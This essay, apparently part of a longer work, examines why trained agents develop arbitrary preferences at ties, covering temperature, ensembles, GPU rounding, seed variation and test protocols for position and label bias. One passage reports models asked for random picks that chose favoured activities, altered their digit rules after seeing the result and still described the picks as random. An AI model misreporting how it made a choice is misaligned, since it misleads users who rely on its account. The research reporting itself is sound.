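Averaging the scores from 100 runs shrinks the typical gap between two options from 1 to 0.1, but at temperature zero even the smallest gap decides every choice. Two such ensembles could therefore have opposite preferences, each as consistent as a single run's. Picking one run at random for each decision avoids this by turning the disagreement between runs into noise that changes from one decision to the next.

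Ensembles preserve any bias their runs share. If the mean gap is 0.5 in favour of left, about 69% of single runs prefer left, but practically every ensemble of 100 does. At temperature zero, averaging makes the runs agree by turning a moderate shared tendency into a fixed rule. An ensemble of 100 also requires a hundred times as much training as a single run.

### Randomising on purpose

An agent is unbiased at a tie only if it chooses each of the equal actions with equal probability. A programmer can add a rule that does this, or training can reward it. A common method is to add an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the policy's choices unpredictable. When two actions earn the same reward, an even split gets the largest bonus, so training pushes a biased policy back towards 50%. A penalty on biased answers can have a similar effect in an experiment with people.

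An entropy bonus pushes a policy only weakly toward an even split when the policy is already close to one. If the bonus is 0.01 times the entropy, a policy that splits its choices 60 to 40 earns only 0.0002 less than one that splits them evenly. A larger bonus keeps choices closer to even but also makes the agent more random where one action is best. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) reports that an unusually large bonus gave the best cooperation between separately trained agents in the card game Hanabi.

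In theory, training can make an agent choose evenly among equally good actions without permanently sacrificing reward. *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method with two temperatures that both fall towards zero, one faster than the other. If the reference policy treats all actions alike, the agent's policy approaches an equal chance of choosing each of the best actions in a given situation. The proof applies in the limit, so an agent that stops training earlier may still favour some of those actions over others.

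Randomising also weakens the bent-coin argument, in which two policies count as different however slight the difference. Suppose an agent draws its actions at a temperature *T* of 0.1, using their estimated values as the scores. If two actions are nearly tied, an error of 0.01 in the estimated difference between their values changes their probabilities by only 2.5 percentage points. Separate runs will almost never have exactly the same policy, but with enough data their policies will be nearly identical. However, the agent will sometimes take the worse action, which reduces the value it obtains by at most about 0.28*T* per choice on average, or 0.028 in this example.

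These runs would share a policy but not always make the same choice, and sometimes the choices have to match. Treutlein and colleagues give the example of two robots that must swerve to avoid a collision. If each run learns its own fixed side, robots from different runs crash about half the time. Unbiased robots that choose a side at random also crash half the time. If every robot swerves right, none crash.

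## Where does the comparison between brains and trained agents fail?

A programmer who dislikes an agent's arbitrary preference can change the agent's sampling temperature, add a tie-breaking rule or average a hundred runs. Nobody can do any of this to a person, so the comparison between brains and trained agents must fail somewhere, even though their parts match well in theory.

| Neural model | Trained agent | Main difference |
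|---|---|---|
| Unequal firing rates (frozen noise) | Trained weights | The model draws the rates at random, while training shapes the weights |
| Spike timing (fast noise) | Random draw of an action | A programmer can turn the draw off |
| Decision threshold | Temperature | The threshold grows with the network, while the temperature is a free setting |
| Two groups with the same distribution of rates | Scores for two options | Two options rarely play the same part in the training data |
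| Individual | Training run | One run can operate as millions of copies |

The threshold in the Poisson model corresponds exactly to the inverse of an agent's temperature. In that model, the log-odds of answering "up" are *θ* ln(*U*/*D*), where *θ* is the threshold and *U* and *D* are the firing rates of the two groups. In an agent with two actions, the log-odds of the favoured action are *g*/*T*, where *g* is the preference gap and *T* is the temperature. The formulas are the same if *g* = ln(*U*/*D*) and *T* = 1/*θ*, so a threshold of 291 spikes is equivalent to a temperature of about 0.0034. At that temperature, the typical gap in a network of 200,000 neurons, only 0.0058, makes the network choose its favoured side 85% of the time, compared with 50.1% at temperature 1.

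### The balance between the two noises

If the modelled brain network grows a hundredfold, the typical gap and the equivalent temperature both become ten times smaller, so the bias stays as strong as before. In an agent, a developer or user sets the temperature, and nothing links it to the size of the network.

The earlier agent had a preference gap of 0.1 in favour of going left. The table shows how often it would go left at different temperatures if the gap shrank with the square root of the network's width (the number of units in each layer).

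| Width | Gap | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature zero | Temperature that shrinks with the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1 | 52.5% | 73% | 100% | 73% |
| 100 times wider | 0.01 | 50.25% | 52.5% | 100% | 73% |
| 10,000 times wider | 0.001 | 50.025% | 50.25% | 100% | 73% |

The last column corresponds to the neural model. At any fixed temperature above zero, an agent's bias vanishes as its gap shrinks to zero, but at a temperature of zero, even a gap of one in a billion determines every choice. Lebovich and colleagues argued that the cortex avoids both outcomes. An agent avoids them only if its gap is about as large as its temperature. The neural model predicts partial biases, like those of most people in the line test, at any size, but in an agent they depend on the temperature setting.

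### Do wider networks agree more?

The square-root rule in the neural model requires neurons to vary roughly independently, but trained weights do not vary independently because each training update changes many of them together. The rule therefore does not settle whether training runs become more alike as networks widen, which depends on how the developer sets up training.

In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023), Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues trained networks of many widths to classify photographs and predict text, in most cases without repeating any examples. As the networks widened, their scores for the same test example converged. The variance between networks with different starting weights was inversely proportional to width, so the typical difference between two runs was inversely proportional to the square root of width. *Adaptive kernel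 predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (2025) gives the same rate in theory. Networks of realistic width often behaved almost like infinitely wide ones. On the easiest photographs, 128 channels per layer were enough, while the text model needed a width of about 4,000, which is within the range of real language models.

These results hold for networks whose starting weights and step sizes follow a scaling rule called the maximal update parameterisation. Vyas and colleagues did not find the same consistency under an older rule. On harder tasks, narrow networks also behaved less like wide ones as training went on. When the networks trained repeatedly on the same photographs, differences on those photographs remained at every width tested, though differences on new photographs still tended towards zero.

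The stage of training also matters. *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations* (2023) describes an experiment with eight networks at each width. After the same amount of training, the wider networks differed more from one another because they learned faster, but at equal training accuracy they differed less.

This is consistent with Summers and Dinneen's finding that the smallest possible change to one starting weight leads to a noticeably different network. Two wide networks can have very different weights and still compute nearly the same scores.

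The evidence for language models is more mixed. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared five training runs at each of five model sizes from the PolyPythia collection, from 14 million to 410 million weights, and measured how much the runs' next-word probabilities differed. Early in training, the runs became more alike as they all learned how common each word is. They then diverged sharply as they began to use context, although every run kept getting better at predicting text. After that, runs of the larger models slowly became more alike again, while those of the smallest ended about as different as they had started.

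The runs agreed well on common words and on function words such as "the", but less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare words, they ended further apart than before training. Several different nouns or verbs can often continue a sentence equally well, so these disagreements are probably closer to ties. The study doesn't isolate the effect of width, because the larger PolyPythia models also have more layers.

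Even if differences between runs vanish as networks get wider, the average gap may not. Suppose the gaps of different runs have a mean of 0.05 in favour of left and a standard deviation of 0.1. About 69% of runs then prefer left. If making the networks four times wider halves the standard deviation, the figure rises to 84%, and at a hundred times the original width practically every run prefers left. The runs cannot come to share a bias like this in the neural model, because its average gap is zero by construction.

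### Rounding at a near-tie

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial language models give varying answers even at temperature zero, a setting that ought to remove fast noise completely. The answers vary because computers round after every addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, adding 0.0016 to 0.0027 and then adding 1 gives 1.0078, whereas adding 0.0016 to 1 and then adding 0.0027 gives exactly 1. The order depends on the design of the graphics processor (GPU) and on how many requests it is handling together in a batch.

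*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model choosing between "know" and "have" as the next word of an answer. "Know" led by 49.75% to 43.91% on one system, but "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% on another. The gap between their log-probabilities had changed by about 0.125, and the two answers differed from that word on. One model's score on a mathematics contest had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. The score did not vary when the model ran with 32-bit numbers.

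How often rounding matters depends on how common near-ties are. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran three language models on three types of GPU. At a typical point in an answer, the gap between the scores of the top two tokens (words or pieces of words) was between 4 and 19, far too large for rounding to reverse. But about 1% of gaps were below 0.1, and in bfloat16, changing the GPU typically moved the gap by 0.063. If this changes roughly three tokens in a thousand, a 300-token answer has a 59% chance of changing somewhere. The models' answers differed between GPUs on 31% to 100% of problems, depending on the model and the test.

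Greater precision makes these changes rarer but doesn't rule them out. Cooper and colleagues found that the share of gaps below a small size is roughly proportional to that size, so numbers ten times as precise leave about a tenth as many changes. Their solution, which fixes the order of most additions, removed all but one of the differences between GPUs. In the remaining case, two tokens had exactly equal scores on one type of GPU, and the program chose the lower-numbered token.

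Rounding is repeatable, though it looks like fast noise to someone using a busy server. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) gave a small model the same text twice, unbatched, and its choices never changed. Processing the text in a batch of 32 changed 62 of 32,640 choices, all with gaps below 0.05. Batches of 16, 32 and 64 had exactly the same effect, so the disturbance comes from a few fixed ways of doing the sum. Nothing makes these favour each option equally often, so rounding is no substitute for a fair coin. The disturbance was exactly eight times as large in bfloat16 as in the more precise float16, so engineers can control it through the number format, just as they can set the temperature.

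Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also tried to make a model less sensitive to rounding by training it to widen the gap between its two highest token scores. Rounding then changed 35% fewer tokens, but accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points. The training rewarded a clear lead for whichever token already scored highest, whether or not it was correct. When two tokens were nearly tied, this would turn a slight arbitrary preference into a strong one, though the experiment did not measure preferences.

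### Preferences that cannot fade

People's biases re-emerge after contrary feedback, and they last for many months even though connections in the brain change. However, Lebovich and colleagues cite an experiment on ambiguous motion in which people's biases drifted considerably over a year but remained correlated with their earlier ones. They also note that repeatedly measuring a bias may help stabilise it.

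An agent's weights are numbers in a file. Testing does not change the file, and in ten years it will produce the same scores, apart from rounding. This accounts for the stability that is so hard to explain in a person. It also means that an agent with fixed weights cannot learn permanently from feedback. If the left-hand route becomes slow, the robot will still prefer left until someone retrains it or changes its context (the text or other input it receives before choosing).

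Context can change a trained agent's preference immediately. A note that the left-hand route is slow today may reverse the preference, and removing the note restores the original preference exactly. People's original biases also returned after a session of biased feedback, but their return took weeks and involved some change in the brain, whereas the agent's weights never changed.

Retraining is the closer comparison, and there is some evidence that old behaviour can return after it. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) reports that language models tend to keep the behaviour they acquired in pretraining. The more thoroughly developers train a model to behave differently, the faster it goes back when they reverse that training. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls this return the rebound effect. The researchers first train a model towards a goal, such as being safe, then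 on reversed or unrelated examples, and finally towards the original goal again. According to their theory, how strongly the model rebounds depends on how narrow a range of answers the first stage taught.

These results suggest that training can hide an old preference without erasing it. A robot that has learned to go right instead of left might drift back towards going left when its developers train it for a different task. However, neither study tested choices between equal options, and reversed training pushes a model towards its old behaviour anyway. The human biases returned without any such push from the experimenters, whereas an agent's old preference cannot return while its weights and context stay the same.

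### Agents that remember

Many agents now keep notes or logs between tasks, which makes them more like people. Suppose a robot starts with a gap of 0.1 in favour of left, chooses at temperature 1, and reads a log of its past choices before each new one. If every "left" in the log adds 0.05 to the gap and every "right" subtracts 0.05, each choice makes the same choice more likely next time, so chance early choices can determine which side the robot comes to favour. Among many identical copies that start with empty logs, about two-thirds would end up going left almost every time and one-third would end up going right.

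These robots would have idiosyncratic biases in the full sense, even though their weights were identical. The history account would be true of them, and anyone could confirm it by reading the logs. If a robot's log were deleted, it would go back to turning left 52.5% of the time.

An agent that continues training while in use changes more deeply, because training updates its weights. Its preference can drift as it did during the original training, and deleting a log will not undo the change. Two copies that train on different experiences become different individuals, so their developer has to track each one separately.

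### One accident in a million copies

Unlike people, trained agents can be copied. In the line test, people's opposite biases cancelled out, so the group was unbiased. If the experimenters had tested 100 copies of the person who answered "up" 18 times out of 20, they would have found a strong bias and might have mistaken it for a general feature of human eyesight.

The same applies to practical effects. Suppose a thousand delivery robots each come from a separate training run, and half go left 90% of the time while the other half go right 90% of the time. When all of them meet an obstacle, about 500 go left, give or take 16. If they are all copies of one left-favouring robot, about 900 go left, and at temperature zero all of them do. An accidental preference from one training run then affects every robot. In the variance formula, copies increase the number of trials but not the number of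 individuals.

Copies can still behave differently at a near-tie if they run on different hardware, so the weights alone are not enough to reproduce a particular choice exactly. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists what a developer would have to record, including the exact text of the prompt, the versions of all the software, the model and number of GPUs, the number format, the other requests in the batch and the state of the random number generator. Even recording all of this does not guarantee an identical result. Cooper and colleagues discovered that one model's standard prompt included the current date, so tests that ran past midnight used different prompts, which changed up to 37.6% of the answers.

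A language model can be made to repeat its output exactly, but this slows it down. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes how Thinking Machines Lab obtained identical output from a language model 1,000 times in a row, with 61.5% less throughput. Another team later reduced the loss to about 34%. The paper calls exact reproducibility a "tractable engineering problem".

### Replaying the past

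Researchers have begun to repeat training just as exactly. The system in *ReplayAudit* (2026) reproduced, bit for bit, all 2,100 fine-tuning steps it was tested on, for models with 7 to 14 billion weights. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a training run in which recorded random seeds fix the order of all the data. An auditor with a single device can rebuild the examples that a cluster used at any step, in the same order, and repeat the step.

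Unlike researchers who study human bias, those who study trained agents can go back to a point before a preference appeared, remove one group of examples and let training continue. If the agent then prefers right instead of left, the removed examples may have caused the original preference.

That conclusion would be premature, because in a deep network almost any change can have such an effect. Summers and Dinneen found an exception in single-layer networks, which stay close to their original path throughout training after a tiny change to their starting weights. In deeper networks, removing the examples might reverse a preference merely by disturbing the run, as changing a single bit could. To find out whether the examples themselves matter, a researcher would have to train the agent many times with them and many times without them, using different seeds. If the examples raised the share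 of runs that prefer left from 50% to 70%, the researcher would need about 90 runs of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the effect. A perfect record of one run shows how its preference arose, but not whether the preference would have arisen without a given event.

### Wiring and history in the same numbers

In the human debate, random wiring and personal history are rival explanations. For a trained agent they are much harder to separate, because

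final weights = starting weights + the sum of all training updates.

A full account of the agent's final weights, which are its wiring, would explain why it prefers to go left. So would a full account of its history, meaning its starting point and every update in training. The two explanations describe the same process at different times.

Researchers can test part of the human question in trained agents by keeping the starting weights and changing the order of the data, or by doing the reverse. In the experiments by Summers and Dinneen, both changes had about the same effect. Lochab and colleagues came close to the thought experiment in which the past contains no asymmetry. Their toy policy started exactly even and still developed a preference in every run. The preference came from the policy's own random choices during training, which are both part of its history and a product of its internal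 workings.

### Falling back on populations

Someone who defends the analogy can accept all these differences and still argue that it holds for populations. The substantial claim about brains was about how preferences vary across individuals built to the same plan. A thousand runs of one training recipe are also a population, and the formula for its variance is the same whether the fast noise comes from spikes or from sampling. On this view, an agent at temperature zero is like a brain whose neurons fire at perfectly regular intervals, which would also give the same answer every time. The defender can add that the neural model's balance between the two noises also depends on assuming that the threshold grows with the square root of the network's size.

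This is a good reply about the spread, but it does not support the prediction that about half the population will prefer each side. In the neural model, that prediction follows from giving both groups of neurons the same distribution of firing rates. Training seldom treats two options so evenly. For example, nearly all the fine-tuned models that Ansari tested chose 7 when asked for a number from 1 to 10. Runs could therefore vary in how strongly they prefer an option while almost all of them favour the same one.

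The population of trained agents is also mostly hypothetical. The hundred people in the line test had a hundred different brains, whereas the developer of a large model usually completes the full training recipe once and releases copies of the result, so the preferences that the other 999 runs would have produced don't affect its users.

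## When can an evaluator average the bias out, and when must it be measured?

Someone who tests a trained agent may want to know what that agent does, or what its training method tends to produce. A warehouse buying copies of one delivery robot needs to measure that robot's bias, because if it goes left at 90% of ties, the left-hand aisles will be crowded. A researcher comparing two training methods wants to know what each method tends to produce, and so can average out the accidental biases of individual runs.

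These questions call for different data. Suppose an evaluator trains *K* agents from one recipe and gives each of them *n* independent trials at the same near-tie. The variance of the average share of choices for A is then

*V*/*K* + *W*/(*Kn*),

where *V* is the variance of the long-run shares between runs and *W* is the trial noise, the average of *p*(1 − *p*). More trials shrink only the second term, while more runs shrink both.

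Now suppose half of all runs choose A 90% of the time and the other half choose it 10% of the time. The recipe's mean is 0.5, *V* is 0.16 and *W* is 0.09.

| Runs | Trials per run | Standard error for the recipe's mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.400 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.127 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.126 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.041 |

One run with 10,000 trials gives a figure within about 0.006 of either 0.9 or 0.1. This measures that agent precisely but provides almost no information about the recipe. Ten runs of 100 trials each use a tenth as many trials in total and estimate the recipe's mean with a standard error of 0.13. However, none of the runs is close to the mean of 0.5, and a recipe whose agents all choose A half the time has the same mean, so the evaluator should also report each run separately.

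### What reruns do to a conclusion

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* describes weeks of comparing training data and recipes for fine-tuning language models to reason in Greek. The team then trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on their test. This 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had measured, so they gave up five conclusions they had already written down. In a later control, carefully selected training examples gave a score of 69.5 and the same number of randomly chosen ones gave 69.0, a difference well within that range.

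One difference remained, although at 6.9 points it was smaller than the range across seeds. It was based on 15 separately trained models, whereas the others came from comparing single runs.

The researchers calculated that reliably testing their largest single-run effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds for each recipe, and that testing an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. These numbers are rough because they depend on a standard deviation estimated from only three runs. The estimate was 4.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.3 to 27.7.

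Across the same three seeds, the typical length of the model's reasoning hardly changed (132, 148 and 152 words), but the share of answers without the requested final line varied widely (10%, 41% and 3%). An evaluator therefore can't infer that a preference is stable across runs from the stability of another trait.

*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for comparing two systems with one run each. Their difference should exceed 2.77 (1.96 × √2) times the standard deviation between seeds. For one measure of how unevenly speech models served different ethnic groups, the threshold was 0.30. In the invented example above, the standard deviation is 0.4 and the threshold would be 1.1. Two shares cannot differ by more than 1, so no comparison of single runs could show that two such recipes differ.

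Evaluating each run several times, however, is sometimes a better use of a budget than adding runs. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, trained 30 small agents with a memory and 30 without one to find a red ball in a grid world, and divided the variation in their scores into parts due to seeds, maps and the random sampling of actions. Extra evaluations helped little in detecting a five-point difference in final success, which took 43 pairs of runs with one evaluation each and 36 with three. They helped more with a yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent had "acquired" the task, where sampling noise accounted for 76% of the variance. Three evaluations per run halved the number of seeds needed to detect a ten-point difference, from 93 to 46.

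The number of test maps also limited precision. With 64 maps, no number of seeds would have been enough to estimate the memoryless agents' success on new maps to within five points. The number of near-ties tested probably sets a similar limit. Testing a hundred runs at one obstacle shows how the recipe behaves at that obstacle, but supporting a claim about obstacles in general requires testing more of them.

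### A test protocol

The options have to be equal, and an evaluator can seldom be sure of that by looking at them, so random assignment is safer. In one experiment in *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) took four answers by a single model to each question and randomly labelled them with the names of four different models. Some answers were surely better than others, but over many shuffles each name would get equally good answers on average, so an unbiased grader would choose each name 25% of the time. On a set of mathematical proofs, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, chose answers attributed to Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and those attributed to OpenAI's GPT-4o in 26%.

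The evaluator should then swap the positions of the options and, separately, their labels. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) did both in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, an audit of demographic bias. Most of their models were "System One" models, which return a choice with probabilities instead of text. Many of the questions gave no evidence for either of two groups. Across 13 model configurations and 11 question categories, reversing two options changed between 0% and 72.6% of the answers. Rerunning the test with the questions shuffled changed only 0.52%, so the swap caused nearly all of the larger changes.

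Swapping the labels showed whether some of the models were responding to an option's position or its letter. On questions about rich and poor people, reversing the options changed 28.8% of the answers of a model called Laya, but exchanging only the letters A and B changed 8.7%, so Laya was mostly following position. For another model, Clef, the figures were 9.5% and 7.5%, so it was mostly following the letters.

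Averaging over positions can make an extreme bias look like neutrality. Mozo Quesada and colleagues also asked models whether the first of two sentences was more stereotypical than the second. Qwen3.5-9B answered yes to nearly every pair, so its probability of picking the stereotypical sentence was 1.000 when that sentence came first and 0.005 when it came second. These average to almost exactly one half. The average is right for a user who always asks in both orders. If the user's software always lists the options in the same order, the position effect will decide real cases and the evaluator has to report it.

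A strong position effect can also hide a real preference. Suppose a model has a preference gap of 1 in favour of A, so it would choose A 73% of the time if position did not matter. Suppose also that being listed first adds 4 to an option's side of the gap. The gap is then 5 when A comes first and −3 when it comes second, so A's share is 99.3% in one order and 4.7% in the other. These shares average to 52%, which makes the model look almost indifferent. Averaging the gaps instead gives (5 − 3) / 2 = 1, the correct figure. An evaluator who can read the probabilities should therefore average the gaps before converting them into shares.

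According to *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), position affects choices mainly when two options are close in value. It can also make a model appear to have a preference it doesn't have. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) describes a test in which Llama 3.1 70B appeared to dislike its own product descriptions, choosing them about 20 percentage points less often than those by other models. But position had decided 72% of the comparisons involving its own descriptions and only 26% of the rest. Among comparisons with the same winner in both orders, it chose its own 2 points more often.

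How often a model reverses its choice when two texts swap places can help explain the reversals. If the model prefers one text and chooses it with probability *p* in either order, its two choices conflict with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 50%. If it ignores the texts and picks the first one with probability *q*, they conflict with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which is at least 50%. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) uses this boundary to separate the two explanations. It estimates that one model, Gemma, chose the first text about 88% of the time, which would reverse its choice in 79% of pairs. Below 50%, the reversal rate can't distinguish an unsteady preference from a mild position effect.

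The next step is to test paraphrases, because a preference may appear with only one wording. The same model can favour 12 or 15 as a random number depending on how its reply begins. If a preference reverses between paraphrases, the evaluator should report the range of results instead of choosing one wording as representative.

The evaluator also needs the probability of each choice, which can be estimated by sampling many answers or read from the model's scores. Ansari calculated the probability of each number by adding up the probabilities of its common spellings, each multiplied by the probability that the model would stop there. Without that multiplication, the total for "1" would include the probability of "17". The calculated probability of the favourite was 57.9%. In a check with 5,000 sampled answers, many of which were not a bare number, the favourite made up 58.7% of the valid ones.

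A model's probabilities can show a preference that isn't visible in its answers. A commercial model called Jev declined to name a group on 99.5% of the ambiguous questions in the demographic audit, so its answers looked almost unbiased. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues scored its probabilities, it leaned towards the stereotype in all 11 categories. In one case, when asked whether a judge or a line cook spoke proper English, it gave 64% to "can't tell", 36% to the judge and 0% to the line cook.

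This method is limited for models that reason before answering, because their choice depends on the reasoning they happen to produce, so there is no single probability to read. Ansari turned the reasoning off, but that may change the bias. Swapping the options changed between 40% and 67% of Qwen3.5-9B's answers with reasoning on, depending on the category, and between 18% and 27% with reasoning off. For a model that people will use with reasoning on, the evaluator has to sample answers.

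### Reading the pattern

If the evaluator has the resources for reruns, the results form a grid. Each cell in the invented figures below gives the share of choices for A when A is listed first and when it is listed second.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared position effect | 90% / 10% | 88% / 12% | 93% / 8% | 89% / 11% |
| Idiosyncratic position effect | 90% / 10% | 13% / 86% | 9% / 92% | 87% / 14% |
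| Shared attachment to content | 90% / 91% | 87% / 88% | 92% / 90% | 89% / 89% |
| Idiosyncratic attachment to content | 90% / 91% | 12% / 10% | 88% / 86% | 9% / 11% |

When the options swap positions, a position effect switches to favoring the other option, while a preference for option A's content still favors A. Only comparing runs can show whether they share either effect. Four runs are barely enough, since they would all agree by chance one time in eight.

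Testing only the released agent is enough to distinguish a preference for an option's position from a preference for its content, and to warn users about the bias. But no number of trials on that agent can show whether other agents share the bias.

### Choices that models present as random

Language models often say they are choosing at random when they have no reason to prefer either option. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation by swapping the order of the options. They asked ten open models to choose between two options, such as a man and a woman, with no grounds for preferring either. They collected 25 answers to each prompt in both orders and kept the cases in which the model described both choices as random. They counted how often the model chose the same target both times. A fair coin would do so in 50% of cases, a model that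 always took the first option in 0%, and one with a fixed favourite in 100%.

For gender, ten models and five sets of questions gave 50 such percentages. Forty-five were above 55%, which indicates a favoured target, and five were below 45%, which indicates a position effect. On questions about who was more likely to have written a toxic sentence, seven of the ten models were above 88%.

A score near 50% would not have shown that a model was unbiased. A model that always chose the man when he came first and tossed a fair coin when he came second would also score 50%, even though it chose the man 75% of the time. Marcuzzi and colleagues were also concerned that they had identified the claims of randomness by searching for keywords, so they told the models outright to answer at random. They conclude that most still answered far from randomly.

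On the toxic sentences, an instruction to answer at random removed most of the bias in one model and almost none in another. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b's lean towards blaming men fell from 0.85 under the ordinary instructions to 0.15, on a scale where 1 means always, while Llama 3.1 70B's fell only from 0.95 to 0.92. All ten models leaned the same way on these sentences under ordinary instructions, so the bias looks shared, and its most likely source is human writing about men and women.

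Betley and colleagues asked whether models follow their own preferences when told to choose at random. They listed 100 weekend activities for a group of friends in Los Angeles, from hiking to hunting, and had each model score every activity from 0 to 100. In separate conversations, they presented each of 10,000 random pairs as a dispute among friends who had agreed to let an outsider decide, and asked the model for a completely random pick. Because the pick is supposed to be random, every pair is an impossible trial, even if the model scores one activity far above the other.

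For GPT-5.5, the correlation between an activity's score and how often the model picked it was 0.82. Giving the model a source of randomness, a tool that returned the current time to the microsecond, lowered the correlation only to 0.53, although the model used the tool every time. It often looked at the time first and then decided which digits would mean which activity. Claude Opus 4.7, which had given 73 points to climbing Mount Baldy and 20.5 to bottle service at a nightclub, changed its rule between two attempts in a way that selected Mount Baldy both times. A coin-flip tool lowered GPT-5.5's correlation to 0.14. It left much less room to choose the rule after seeing the result, since heads naturally means the first option.

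Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias at maximum reasoning, and bias generally fell as models reasoned more. Models rarely reported favouring an activity, in their answers or in the available summaries of their reasoning. Most described the pick as random or as their best attempt at randomness. Users who want a random choice therefore have good reason to toss a coin themselves.

The preferences in this experiment are at least partly explained, because the models' own scores predict them. But the scores could reflect what a model expects to be good for the friends, in which case it would be trying to help them. Betley and colleagues collected separate scores for the users' welfare and found that the preference scores usually predicted the picks better. Some controversial activities had high welfare scores but low preference scores, and the models seldom picked them. However, the two sets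 of scores were too closely correlated for these results to settle whether the models were trying to help.

### Does a stable bias count as a preference?

Economists often infer preferences from choices alone, and on that view a bias that survives swaps and paraphrases is a preference. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) apply this view to language models in *AI Revealed Preferences*. They define a preference as a stable disposition to choose, so they can leave aside whether models feel anything. Their 20 models had to choose between two tasks and then do the one they chose, and the researchers statistically removed the effect of position.

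Nearly all the models preferred questions resembling what models write when left free to write anything, and avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. The gap between the most and least popular types of question typically corresponded to a 97% chance of choosing the more popular one. The models also agreed with one another, with a median correlation of 0.79 across types of question, so these biases are mainly shared.

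Wang and colleagues also checked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If training had settled each pair by a separate coin toss, a quarter of all triples would form cycles. Cycles became rarer as models became more capable, which suggests that something more general than separate accidents guides their choices. But coherent choices can still be arbitrary in other ways. For example, a program that always takes the lowest-numbered option never produces a cycle.

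In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) argue that forcing a model to choose can produce artificial preferences. They asked 24 models which of two values, such as privacy and truthfulness, mattered more, and allowed them to answer "equal preference" or "depends". Between 48% and 100% of each model's answers were neutral. Excluding these answers made the resulting rankings better predictors of forced choices in concrete dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When models could also give neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them.

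Some of the preferences therefore seem robust, while others seem to exist only because the test demands an answer. Marcuzzi and colleagues' results are consistent with this. On one set of ambiguous questions about gender, all ten models chose a neutral option at least 80% of the time when they had one, and the bias in the remaining answers shrank for nine of the ten. But Jev's probabilities suggest that a neutral answer could itself be a trained habit of caution.

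Consistency is also weak evidence of a preference because someone who can't compare two options may have a reason to keep choosing the same one. *Randomization vs. Selection* shows that such a person may lose money by choosing at random. Suppose someone can't decide whether a seaside holiday or a mountain holiday is better, even if the seaside one comes with a £10 voucher. Starting with the seaside holiday and the voucher, they might swap it for the mountains, then swap the mountains for the seaside without the voucher, and end up £10 worse off. Always selecting the mountains avoids the loss, but an observer would then see a consistent choice by someone who has no view on which holiday is better. Stone, in *The Concept of Picking*, also distinguishes picking from acting on a brute desire or a hunch, though all three can look the same from outside.

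One way to tell a tie-breaking rule from a preference is to make the favoured option worse and see whether the agent still chooses it. If a robot that always goes left at ties switches as soon as the left-hand route is 1% longer, going left was only its way of breaking ties. If it still goes left when that route is 20% longer, it is giving up reward, and it becomes reasonable to call this a preference, unless the robot has misjudged the distance.

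A preference must be more than stable to count as a value. Betley and colleagues reserve the word for preferences that reflect "non-arbitrary general principles". They include preferences among leisure activities because the low-scoring activities shared themes such as moral controversy or possible harm to the user. A preference for the number 17 doesn't qualify, and neither does ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins, which OpenAI traced to a reward for a playful style. A model's avoidance of hunting trips would come closer to qualifying if the model also declined to recommend fur coats and gave less weight to arguments for bullfighting.

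If ten agents trained with the same recipe all avoid hunting, something in the data or the rewards probably taught them to. If they split five to five, the recipe did not determine which way each agent would lean, so the released agent's choice should not be read as a value its developers instilled. That agent could still have the preference, and the preference would be no weaker for having arisen by accident.
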